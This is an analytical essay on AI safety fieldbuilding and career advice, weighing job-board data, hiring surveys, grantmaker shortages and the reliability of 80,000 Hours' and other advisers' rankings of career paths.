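The case for fieldbuilding is that an hour spent helping others can lead to many hours of their work. The main example in 80,000 Hours' review is BlueDot Impact, which has run courses on AI risk since 2021. The courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot's seven staff would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

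The 10% is an assumption, though some evidence suggests that such programs matter. Coefficient surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific fieldbuilding project among the most important influences on their path. The survey could not reach people whom a project had discouraged.

The bigger problem is that the calculation counts a graduate's whole career, even if someone else would have taken the same job. Suppose a fieldbuilder trains 40 people and raises each one's chance of getting a job in the field by ten percentage points. Four more of them would then get jobs, and if each stayed for three years, they would do 12 years of work. How much of that work the fieldbuilder added depends on who would have had the jobs otherwise.

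| What happens to the four | Years of work added |
|---|---|
| They fill jobs that would have stayed empty | 12 |
| They replace people who would have been 80% as good | 2.4 |
| They replace people who would have been 95% as good | 0.6 |
| The jobs or mentors they need turn out not to exist | 0 |

A fieldbuilder who had spent the year on direct work would have added one year, so direct work would have been the better choice in the last two cases. The same correction would cut BlueDot's 100 careers to 20 if the people its graduates replaced were 80% as good, and to five if they were 95% as good. Five ten-year careers would total 50 years, still more than the 35 years that seven people could have worked since 2021.

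80,000 Hours argues that the best candidate for a job is often much better than the next best. This is more plausible for senior jobs than for junior research posts, which attract many good applicants. Employers also told MATS that there are too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones. Another research course may therefore have a multiplier close to zero, while a program that trains managers or creates new kinds of jobs could have a large one. The Tarbell Fellowship, for example, creates new kinds of jobs by paying writers a stipend to cover AI in professional newsrooms.

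Fieldbuilders and grantmakers can multiply harm too. One reader of a Coefficient recruiting post pointed to the funder's old grant to OpenAI, which he said looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

### How many people are in training

The most-cited estimate of supply comes from Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation, which runs a workspace and fellowships. They counted more than 20 research fellowships and expected these to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. They found only about seven programs for other roles, with about 300 places in total. They published these numbers while announcing their own program for generalists, so they had an interest in showing a gap. It's also unclear whether the larger figure includes policy researchers. Kairos and Constellation seem to count them, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the same range for technical fellowships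 alone.

By these figures, there are about seven or eight research trainees for each trainee in the other roles. Kairos and Constellation also estimate that the field currently has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, a ratio of roughly ten to one. Relative to existing jobs, the other roles therefore get at least their share of training places, so the argument for a shortage has to rest on how hard the jobs are to fill. Kairos and Constellation say that a research opening often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the basic requirements.

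In March 2026, Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including program leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs would raise it to 70 to 90. If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average.

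### What 3,654 job postings show

The largest set of figures on demand comes from 80,000 Hours' job board. A 2026 analysis covered the 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared there between March 13, 2023 and March 9, 2026. Each posting has one or more tags for the main skills it requires, and the analysis counted how often each tag appeared, alone and in combination. It identified leadership posts by title words such as "chief", "head" or "director".

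| Skill | All postings (3,654) | AI companies (645) | Leadership posts (349) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 7% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 49% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | Not reported | 52% |

Until mid-2024 the operations tag also covered strategy, so the true share for operations is probably closer to 15%. The most common skill pairs were research with policy (11% of postings) and research with software engineering (10%). Security and software engineering appeared together in 6%.

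The AI companies asked for security skills more often than research skills. They placed 46% of all the postings that listed security skills, so a handful of rich employers account for much of this demand. This is consistent with the case for security careers, but it is weak evidence of what a small nonprofit needs.

Only 9% of leadership posts were tagged as needing research skills. One in five combined management with operations, and others combined it with strategy or policy. The analysis concluded that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong approach. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, partly because the tags record only the most important skills, so a director who must understand research might have no research tag. The method also excludes posts with titles such as "research lead", which are leadership posts too and would surely have raised the 9%.

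The number of job postings shows how much employers advertise, but not how hard each job is to fill or how much difference it could make. A job filled in a week counts the same as one that stays open for eight months. The count can also differ from the number of openings, because employers may advertise one post twice or hire several people through one posting. Research had more than twice as many postings as operations, but if Kairos and Constellation are right about applicants, an operations post is much harder to fill.

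The board is also a biased sample. 80,000 Hours' staff choose which jobs to list according to their own view of what has impact, so the postings can't independently confirm their career advice. Large employers with formal hiring dominate some categories. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, placed 215 of the 386 postings from public institutions. Organizations fill many senior jobs without advertising, so the board probably misses many of the posts that employers find hardest to fill. Even 80,000 Hours' headhunters are unfamiliar with much of the market. The organization said in August 2026 that about half the people hired through its searches had never been in its database.

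### Many applicants, few with experience

Interviews and surveys show which jobs are hard to fill better than job postings do. 80,000 Hours reports that in two surveys, its own and a grantmaker's, organizations said they struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts. BlueDot Impact spoke with more than ten hiring managers, who wanted people able to lead a project without supervision. They accepted experience from outside AI safety if the person clearly cared about the risks. BlueDot presents its own introductory course as the answer, though the course is free.

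*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders of organizations and recruiters. One organization received 670 applications for a single job. If each took an hour, applicants spent 670 hours in total, or about 17 working weeks. At the screening times the interviewees mentioned, from 30 seconds to five minutes per application, the employer would have spent between six and 56 hours reading them.

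Some posts still stay empty for months. Several employers preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire, and one senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. One employer found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials. But another said that at least 20 candidates in each round looked ready to advance immediately, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage. A commenter on *A plea to the laid off from an ex Googler* similarly wrote that their organization had turned down good people after receiving a large number of qualified applications.

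These accounts come from different employers and jobs, and few specify which jobs drew the good candidates. The most likely explanation is that senior managers who know the field are scarce, but career advisers and recruiters often describe this as a shortage of people in general.

In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asked why strong candidates kept failing if the need was so urgent. Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, answered that applicants often lack the particular skills or knowledge a job requires, and that organizations may not have enough managers to absorb more people. Nick replied that the field should then spend more on managers and training. Another reader compared 80,000 Hours to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. By June, 80,000 Hours had added a label on scaling organizations, which partly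 answers Nick. The other reader's complaint still applies when recruiters ask for "more people" without saying which kind.

### Whether employers overlook outsiders

Employers often reject experienced professionals for lacking "context", meaning knowledge of AI safety and of the organization's priorities. 80,000 Hours defends this practice for senior jobs because ordinary business experience isn't enough for some of the decisions involved. A chief operating officer, for example, may have to set a budget that depends on how fast AI will progress, or decide which groups to work with. Many organizations therefore promote their own junior staff. One expert said they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the leaders on strategy.

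People disagree about how long it takes to learn enough about AI risk for these jobs. In 80,000 Hours' 2025 survey of 38 leaders, respondents named chiefs of staff among the hardest people to find. Several said that one course or fellowship could give a talented person enough context for jobs outside technical research. In eight separate interviews, some employers thought a competent senior professional could learn the context in weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years to develop. One reader with experience running an AI safety group doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring.

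The sharpest exchange was over a claim in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that there were close to no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside the AI safety community, apart from people who had organized effective altruism groups. When one reader questioned this, the post's author replied that such people exist but don't belong to any obvious community that an employer could approach. Another reader called the claim astounding, noting that the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization, is 130 years old and has chapters in every state, and that labor, religious and voter registration movements also employ experienced organizers. This reader suggested that employers might not be looking in the right places.

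The critics have the stronger argument. A union organizer has spent years persuading strangers to give up their evenings, and many fieldbuilding jobs need that skill. Outsiders are a riskier choice for jobs that involve telling others which AI problems to work on, because someone who knows little about the field could misdirect dozens of careers. An employer could start them on events or local groups and pair them with a colleague who knows the research. Nobody seems to have compared outsiders hired this way with insiders, so both sides are relying on anecdotes.

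Prejudice about other professions may also be a factor. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, much of it in government, wrote that several people had told her former government employees were too rigid for AI work. But her job had consisted largely of making decisions about new problems with too little information.

### Whether grantmakers need experience

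In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser of Coefficient (posting as lukeprog, 2026) wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, the money would usually wait another year. The hire is therefore worth the loss that the delay would cause, which is much less than $30 million. Under the simple model used earlier, powerful AI has about a 21% chance of arriving within a year if the median forecast is three years away, and 7% if it is nine. If money were useless afterwards and equally useful at any time before, a year's delay would waste an average of about $6 million in the first case and $2 million in the second. The loss would be larger if a founder took another job while waiting.

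Readers questioned whether the funder needed more staff. Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated from older headcounts to estimate that about 1,400 people work in AI safety, or 28 for each of 50 grantmakers. At about ten people per organization, each grantmaker would cover only about three organizations. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that much of the job is creating new projects.

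The blogger Scott Alexander named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars. He couldn't see how that fund could be doing good while Coefficient was begging for staff and these organizations still lacked money. Muehlhauser replied that some organizations want a wider range of donors, and that others are in a queue or would use extra money less well than Coefficient requires. Part of the shortage therefore comes from how carefully Coefficient investigates, and it could relieve that part without hiring anyone, though searching for a founder is harder to speed up. Hazell says funders have already begun to investigate less rigorously than they did a year ago.

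Alexander had also understood from Hazell that grantmakers needed at least six years of work experience. He wrote that if this was true, funders should say so before thousands of people apply in vain. Hazell said this was a misunderstanding, and Muehlhauser pointed to four colleagues who were hired during or soon after their studies and quickly directed a lot of money. Another reader noted that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient, still tells readers that even entry-level jobs are hard to get without both professional experience and knowledge of AI safety.

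Some critics think grantmakers have the wrong experience. One counted nearly four academic researchers for every expert in political advocacy at the major AI safety funders, and argued that this biases the funders toward research. A grantmaker quoted anonymously in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* answered that advocates learn less from experience than people expect, because they rarely find out which of their actions worked. That is true, but grantmakers see even less of the results. A team that funds political work should include someone who has worked in a legislature, because that person can at least tell whether a plan is based on a misunderstanding of how bills pass.

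Recent graduates can evidently do the job, but Muehlhauser says Coefficient can hire only a limited number before it needs more experienced people to manage them. A senior applicant's ability to train juniors is therefore as valuable as skill in choosing grants. A junior applicant could practice, as 80,000 Hours suggests, by reading Effective Altruism Funds' payout reports and working out what to ask before renewing a grant.

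## Where advisers disagree and how reliable their rankings are

Someone deciding whether to train as a grantmaker or an engineer can get a second opinion on 80,000 Hours' advice. Karnofsky's 2023 list on Cold Takes, *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, covers many of the same topics. *Introducing Probably Good* (Nevo and Nevo, 2020) announced a nonprofit that would fit career advice to each person's values, circumstances and motivations. Successif, another advisory organization, helps mid-career professionals move into work on AI risk and described its services in *Join our AI program* (2023). Researchers such as Ngo also publish advice.

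| Adviser | Paths it favors | Does it rank them? | Whom it advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | In June 2026, six "key bottlenecks", five of them in AI | Numbered as late as September 2025; labels instead by June 2026 | A wide audience that shares its priorities |
| Karnofsky (Cold Takes) | Safety research, security, government, politics, forecasting | No | People convinced that AI could make this the most important century |
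| Probably Good | Depends on the person's values and chosen cause | No single order for everyone | People with many different causes and backgrounds |
| Successif | Trains people for media advocacy, policy advocacy, policy analysis and governance research | Publishes part of a list of high-impact roles | Mid-career and senior professionals |
| Ngo (*AGI safety career advice*) | Alignment research and governance | No, he puts fit first | Mainly students and people early in their careers |

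### Different readers, different beliefs

Some of these differences arise because the advisers serve different audiences. Successif wants people who can start without years of study and who can manage and mentor others, so it has little reason to discuss PhDs. Probably Good isn't offering a rival ranking of AI careers, because it sends people to 80,000 Hours if they already strongly endorse longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority.

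Audience also affects which jobs an adviser mentions. Karnofsky includes jobs that hardly exist yet, such as writing safety standards for AI companies, and warns that people who take them will get almost no guidance. Ngo has a friend who worked at four leading alignment organizations in jobs that didn't exist until she proposed them, a path that a list written for a million visitors can't easily recommend.

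Other differences come from beliefs about AI. In 2023 Karnofsky thought one more good person in security might help as much as one more in alignment research. He considered security the easier path for beginners, because they could learn from the many security professionals working outside AI, and he wanted people to start many years before AI became extremely powerful. By 2026, when many people expected powerful AI within a few years, 80,000 Hours recommended the path mainly to those who already had security experience. The two recommendations are compatible if the main change was in how soon people expected powerful AI.

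The disagreement about what AI governance most needs is harder to explain away. Ngo told a reader that governance mainly lacked good concrete proposals, and that public support would grow anyway as companies released more powerful systems. Another reader replied that good proposals already existed and needed political backing. Michael Dickens, who reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organizations for the research group Rethink Priorities, sided more with the second view and found that advocacy and communication to get policies implemented were neglected. Events have partly supported both views. Most Americans now think AI is developing too fast, as Ngo's view would suggest, though campaigners may deserve some credit. But Congress still lacks the votes for strict rules, which supports the view that proposals need more political backing.

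Researchers also disagree about projects within a single path. Ngo advised newcomers against John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, which asks whether different minds tend to form the same concepts, because he found criticism of its core ideas convincing. A reader pointed out that the two critiques he cited thought the core ideas were promising and criticized other aspects of the work. According to Cold Takes, most people who work on alignment consider a lot of their colleagues' work "useless at best". If even half of them are right, the choice of project, which a ranking of paths doesn't cover, may matter more than the choice between research and governance.

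### Shared sources and a shared funder

In a 2023 forum post, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a user asked how the staff produced their rankings. Arden Koehler, the website director, answered that there was no vote. Koehler started from the previous list, surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, and made the final judgment. The organization had two research staff at the time and did not publish the surveys. It often moved a path up or down without first redoing the review. It had also stopped publishing numerical scores for problems because the estimates behind them did not drive the staff's views. This was more honest than keeping the scores, but it left outsiders with less to check.

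80,000 Hours' *Research process and principles* acknowledges that experts tend to overrate their own field. The staff try to correct for this by using their own judgment and asking accomplished generalists outside the field. But most of their outside advisers share their basic worldview, and the staff admit they would probably struggle to find out if it were deeply mistaken. Koehler said the usual obstacle to consulting more specialists was finding credible ones with time to spare, rather than a difference in values.

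A survey of experts is less informative when they share the same views. If an adviser averages the opinions of n experts, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as accurate as one from n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9 independent experts. Asking a thousand people from the same network would raise it only to 2.0, so adding a handful of well-informed outsiders would help far more. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI career advisers. If it were 0.1, the 20 experts would be equivalent to about seven independent ones.

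Funding connects many of the same people. By January 2026, 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to its page *Our donors*. When 80,000 Hours moved governance to first place in 2024, it recommended as further reading Open Philanthropy's description of the governance staff it would like to see, and disclosed the funding in a footnote. Probably Good had received $300,000 from Open Philanthropy by April 2022, according to EA Forum's *Probably Good*.

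Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he wrote his list. He disclosed in footnotes that his wife was president of Anthropic and held shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, and that he sat on the boards of two of the nonprofits he named as possible employers. He also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had supported MATS, whose hiring studies are some of the best evidence on the field.

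This can cause errors even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose the main funder overestimated the value of policy research. It would pay for more institutes, and the institutes would advertise more jobs. An adviser could then take the new jobs as a sign that the path had improved. 80,000 Hours counted the growth in governance jobs among its reasons for the 2024 change. Governments created some of that growth, but jobs that a funder pays for are weak evidence that the funder was right about the value of the work.

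80,000 Hours supports its case for careers in scaling organizations partly with hiring managers' reports that they rarely find applicants who combine management experience with knowledge of AI safety. Hiring managers know their own vacancies better than anyone, but they are also biased, because employers benefit from every additional good applicant and lose little by rejecting the others, so they nearly always want more people to apply. Successif's market research also relies on interviews with experts and professionals in AI, along with organizations' strategy documents, so where it agrees with 80,000 Hours, the agreement may add little evidence.

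### Training takes longer than a ranking lasts

The top of 80,000 Hours' list changed after about 43 months, then again after 29. The list was still numbered in September 2025 but had lost its numbers by June 2026, at most 22 months after the second change. Counting that as a third change, the average gap is about 31 months. If changes came at random at that rate, the chance of the top staying the same would be about 91% over a three-month course, 56% over the 18 months it can take to learn conversational Mandarin, 15% over a five-year PhD, and 7% over seven years spent on a computing degree and a first security job. Three changes are far too few to give a reliable rate, but even if they came half as often, a PhD student would usually see at least one.

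However, a change at the top of the ranking does not necessarily hurt anyone. A student who began a six-year PhD in September 2018, when technical research ranked second, would have finished in September 2024, when it ranked second again. The job market changed far more than the ranking over those years.

Readers also take a while to catch up when advice changes. 80,000 Hours' *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* noted this as early as 2018, adding that the staff's views had changed a lot. Even people who act on the latest advice may find that their work goes out of date quickly, as 80,000 Hours now warns those who go into AI security.

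Waiting for better job options sometimes helps. In Cold Takes' *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, Karnofsky recalled that he had found it hard to point to concrete opportunities about two years earlier. By the time he wrote the post, he could name promising jobs at well-developed organizations for people who knew little about AI.

One effective altruist changed their advice 15 months before 80,000 Hours put governance back above technical research. In a forum post urging more people to try technical safety research, the author estimated that only 100 to 200 people did it full-time. They were about 70% confident that more than half of effective altruists early in their careers should try it, usually for a few months. In May 2023 the author added a note withdrawing that conclusion. They wrote that most of these people should now try to contribute to governance,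 unless they had exceptional research talent or fitted something else very well. The author had come to see governance as more tractable than before, and alignment research as less so.

The author still endorsed much of the original reasoning, including the rule that people should start with the most important path and leave it only for good reasons of personal fit. Under that rule, revising one estimate at the top of the ranking changes the advice for almost everybody. Ngo starts from personal fit, so the same revision would change his advice for far fewer people.

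Someone who had followed the original post would have lost a few months at most, a much smaller loss than a PhD. Even a few months could matter, since a reader with knowledge of policy work had warned that months of self-study in machine learning might set back a policy career, and the author had softened the post in response. Another reader estimated that if powerful AI had a 5% chance of arriving each year and a person's productivity grew by 30% a year until it was 100 times higher, starting a year later would reduce their lifetime impact by 6.6%. Retraining for a year would then be worthwhile if it made them at least 7% more productive afterwards. With a median forecast of three years until powerful AI, the annual chance is 21%, and a year's delay would reduce lifetime impact by at least 21%.

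### When advice changes the shortage

Publicizing a shortage can attract enough people to end it. Suppose an adviser with a million visitors a year correctly reports that a path has 40 jobs nobody can fill. If one visitor in 10,000 trains for the path, 100 people will finish at about the same time, and 60 of them will find no job there. Employers benefit because they can choose the best 40. An adviser who looks only at the field's progress could count this as a success, even though most of the people who took the advice were worse off.

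It's unclear how often this happens. 80,000 Hours does have influence among effective altruists. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* cites a 2022 survey of about 3,500 of them, in which 58% said it had been important in getting them involved. Technical research roughly fits the pattern, since employers lacked engineers in 2021 and had plenty of junior applicants by late 2025. But ChatGPT appeared in between and drew many people in without any adviser's help. A shortage of senior people is also slow to correct, because newcomers need years of experience.

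Successif kept part of its list of high-impact roles private to avoid helping people without altruistic motives get those jobs. This may reduce crowding, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the whole list, and an employer could miss a better candidate who lacks those motives.

Advice can also affect the evidence for later advice. 80,000 Hours learns a good deal from the people it advises, many of whom have experience in the fields it cares about. People who followed its advice but failed to enter one of these fields and went back to their old profession are harder to find and consult than those who got in, so the staff may hear too little from them.

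### What the advisers reply

All the advisers admit to uncertainty. Koehler called ranking "messy", and 80,000 Hours says there is "no doubt" that its current answers are wrong in many ways. These admissions are a good response to the charge that the list is falsely precise, but a weaker one to the worry about shared sources. A rough estimate might be wrong in any direction, while people with the same worldview tend to make the same mistakes.

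They also reply that fit usually matters more than rank. *AGI safety career advice* goes furthest, saying that the difference between a great and a mediocre fit "swamps" the other differences between most pairs of AI safety jobs. If so, an error in the ranking does limited harm. But newcomers often don't know their fit, so a prominent list may influence them more than its publishers intend. Ngo suggests hands-on projects that quickly show whether someone is making progress. Karnofsky would rather people build skills outside AI than rush into an AI job that suits them only moderately.

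The third reply is that advisers should change their minds when the evidence changes. An adviser who had kept the 2018 list until now would clearly have given worse advice. 80,000 Hours tries to reason in a Bayesian way, starting from a prior guess and adjusting it as evidence comes in. But if the staff were estimating something fixed, their rankings should have changed less often as evidence accumulated, and they changed more often. Either the value of the paths really was changing, as the staff said in 2024, or the top two were so close that a little evidence could reverse them. If the value was changing, someone starting a five-year course needs a forecast of what the field will lack when they finish, rather than an estimate of where one more person would help today.

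### What happened to people who took the advice

In 2019 a reader asked for such forecasts, five to ten years ahead. That year an applicant had described on the Effective Altruism Forum how hard it was to get a job at an effective altruist organization. The applicant had heard about "talent gaps" and assumed that a generally capable person would get a job fairly easily. Todd had already explained that the term meant a shortage of particular skills, but by then the misunderstanding was widespread. A writer who was about to join 80,000 Hours conceded that its articles might have contributed. The staff knew most about organizations inside the movement and had focused on senior jobs, while many readers were just starting out.

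In the same discussion, an undergraduate English major wondered whether to aim for a job in operations management. If the student had given up in 2019 because the jobs were scarce, they might have missed the recovery in demand for operations staff by 2022.

One forum user wrote that the movement did a terrible job of telling people how hard it was to find work in AI safety, and suggested that programs publish their odds, such as 10 places for 300 applicants. Another thought the risk was low for people who learned machine learning, since other employers also want that skill, but higher for those who prepared for governance or fieldbuilding. This user also wrote that career guides seem written for people who can afford months without a salary.

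Successif's *Challenges from career transitions and what to expect* draws on more than 400 advising sessions with over 200 professionals. Its advisers tell readers to expect rejection, because some jobs attract more than a thousand applicants. One client spoke to about 100 people before finding a suitable role. Another volunteered for four organizations, none of which had advertised the work, and eventually joined an advisory board. Successif doesn't say how many clients found jobs, so readers can't tell whether the first client was typical or unusually lucky.

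80,000 Hours asked its users in 2022 how its work and other effective altruist resources had affected their career plans. Changes in plans are easier to measure than results, but a person who changed plans might never have been hired, or might have made the same change without advice.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. An advisory service with more good applicants than places could choose among the borderline ones at random, then compare where those it accepted and those it turned away were working three years later. It would need about 690 people in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share with jobs in AI safety. 80,000 Hours' advisers speak to more than a thousand people a year, so a study of that size is feasible if enough applicants are borderline. It would measure whether advice helps people get these jobs. Testing whether higher-ranked jobs do more good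 than lower-ranked ones would be much harder, because it would require measuring how much good each job does.
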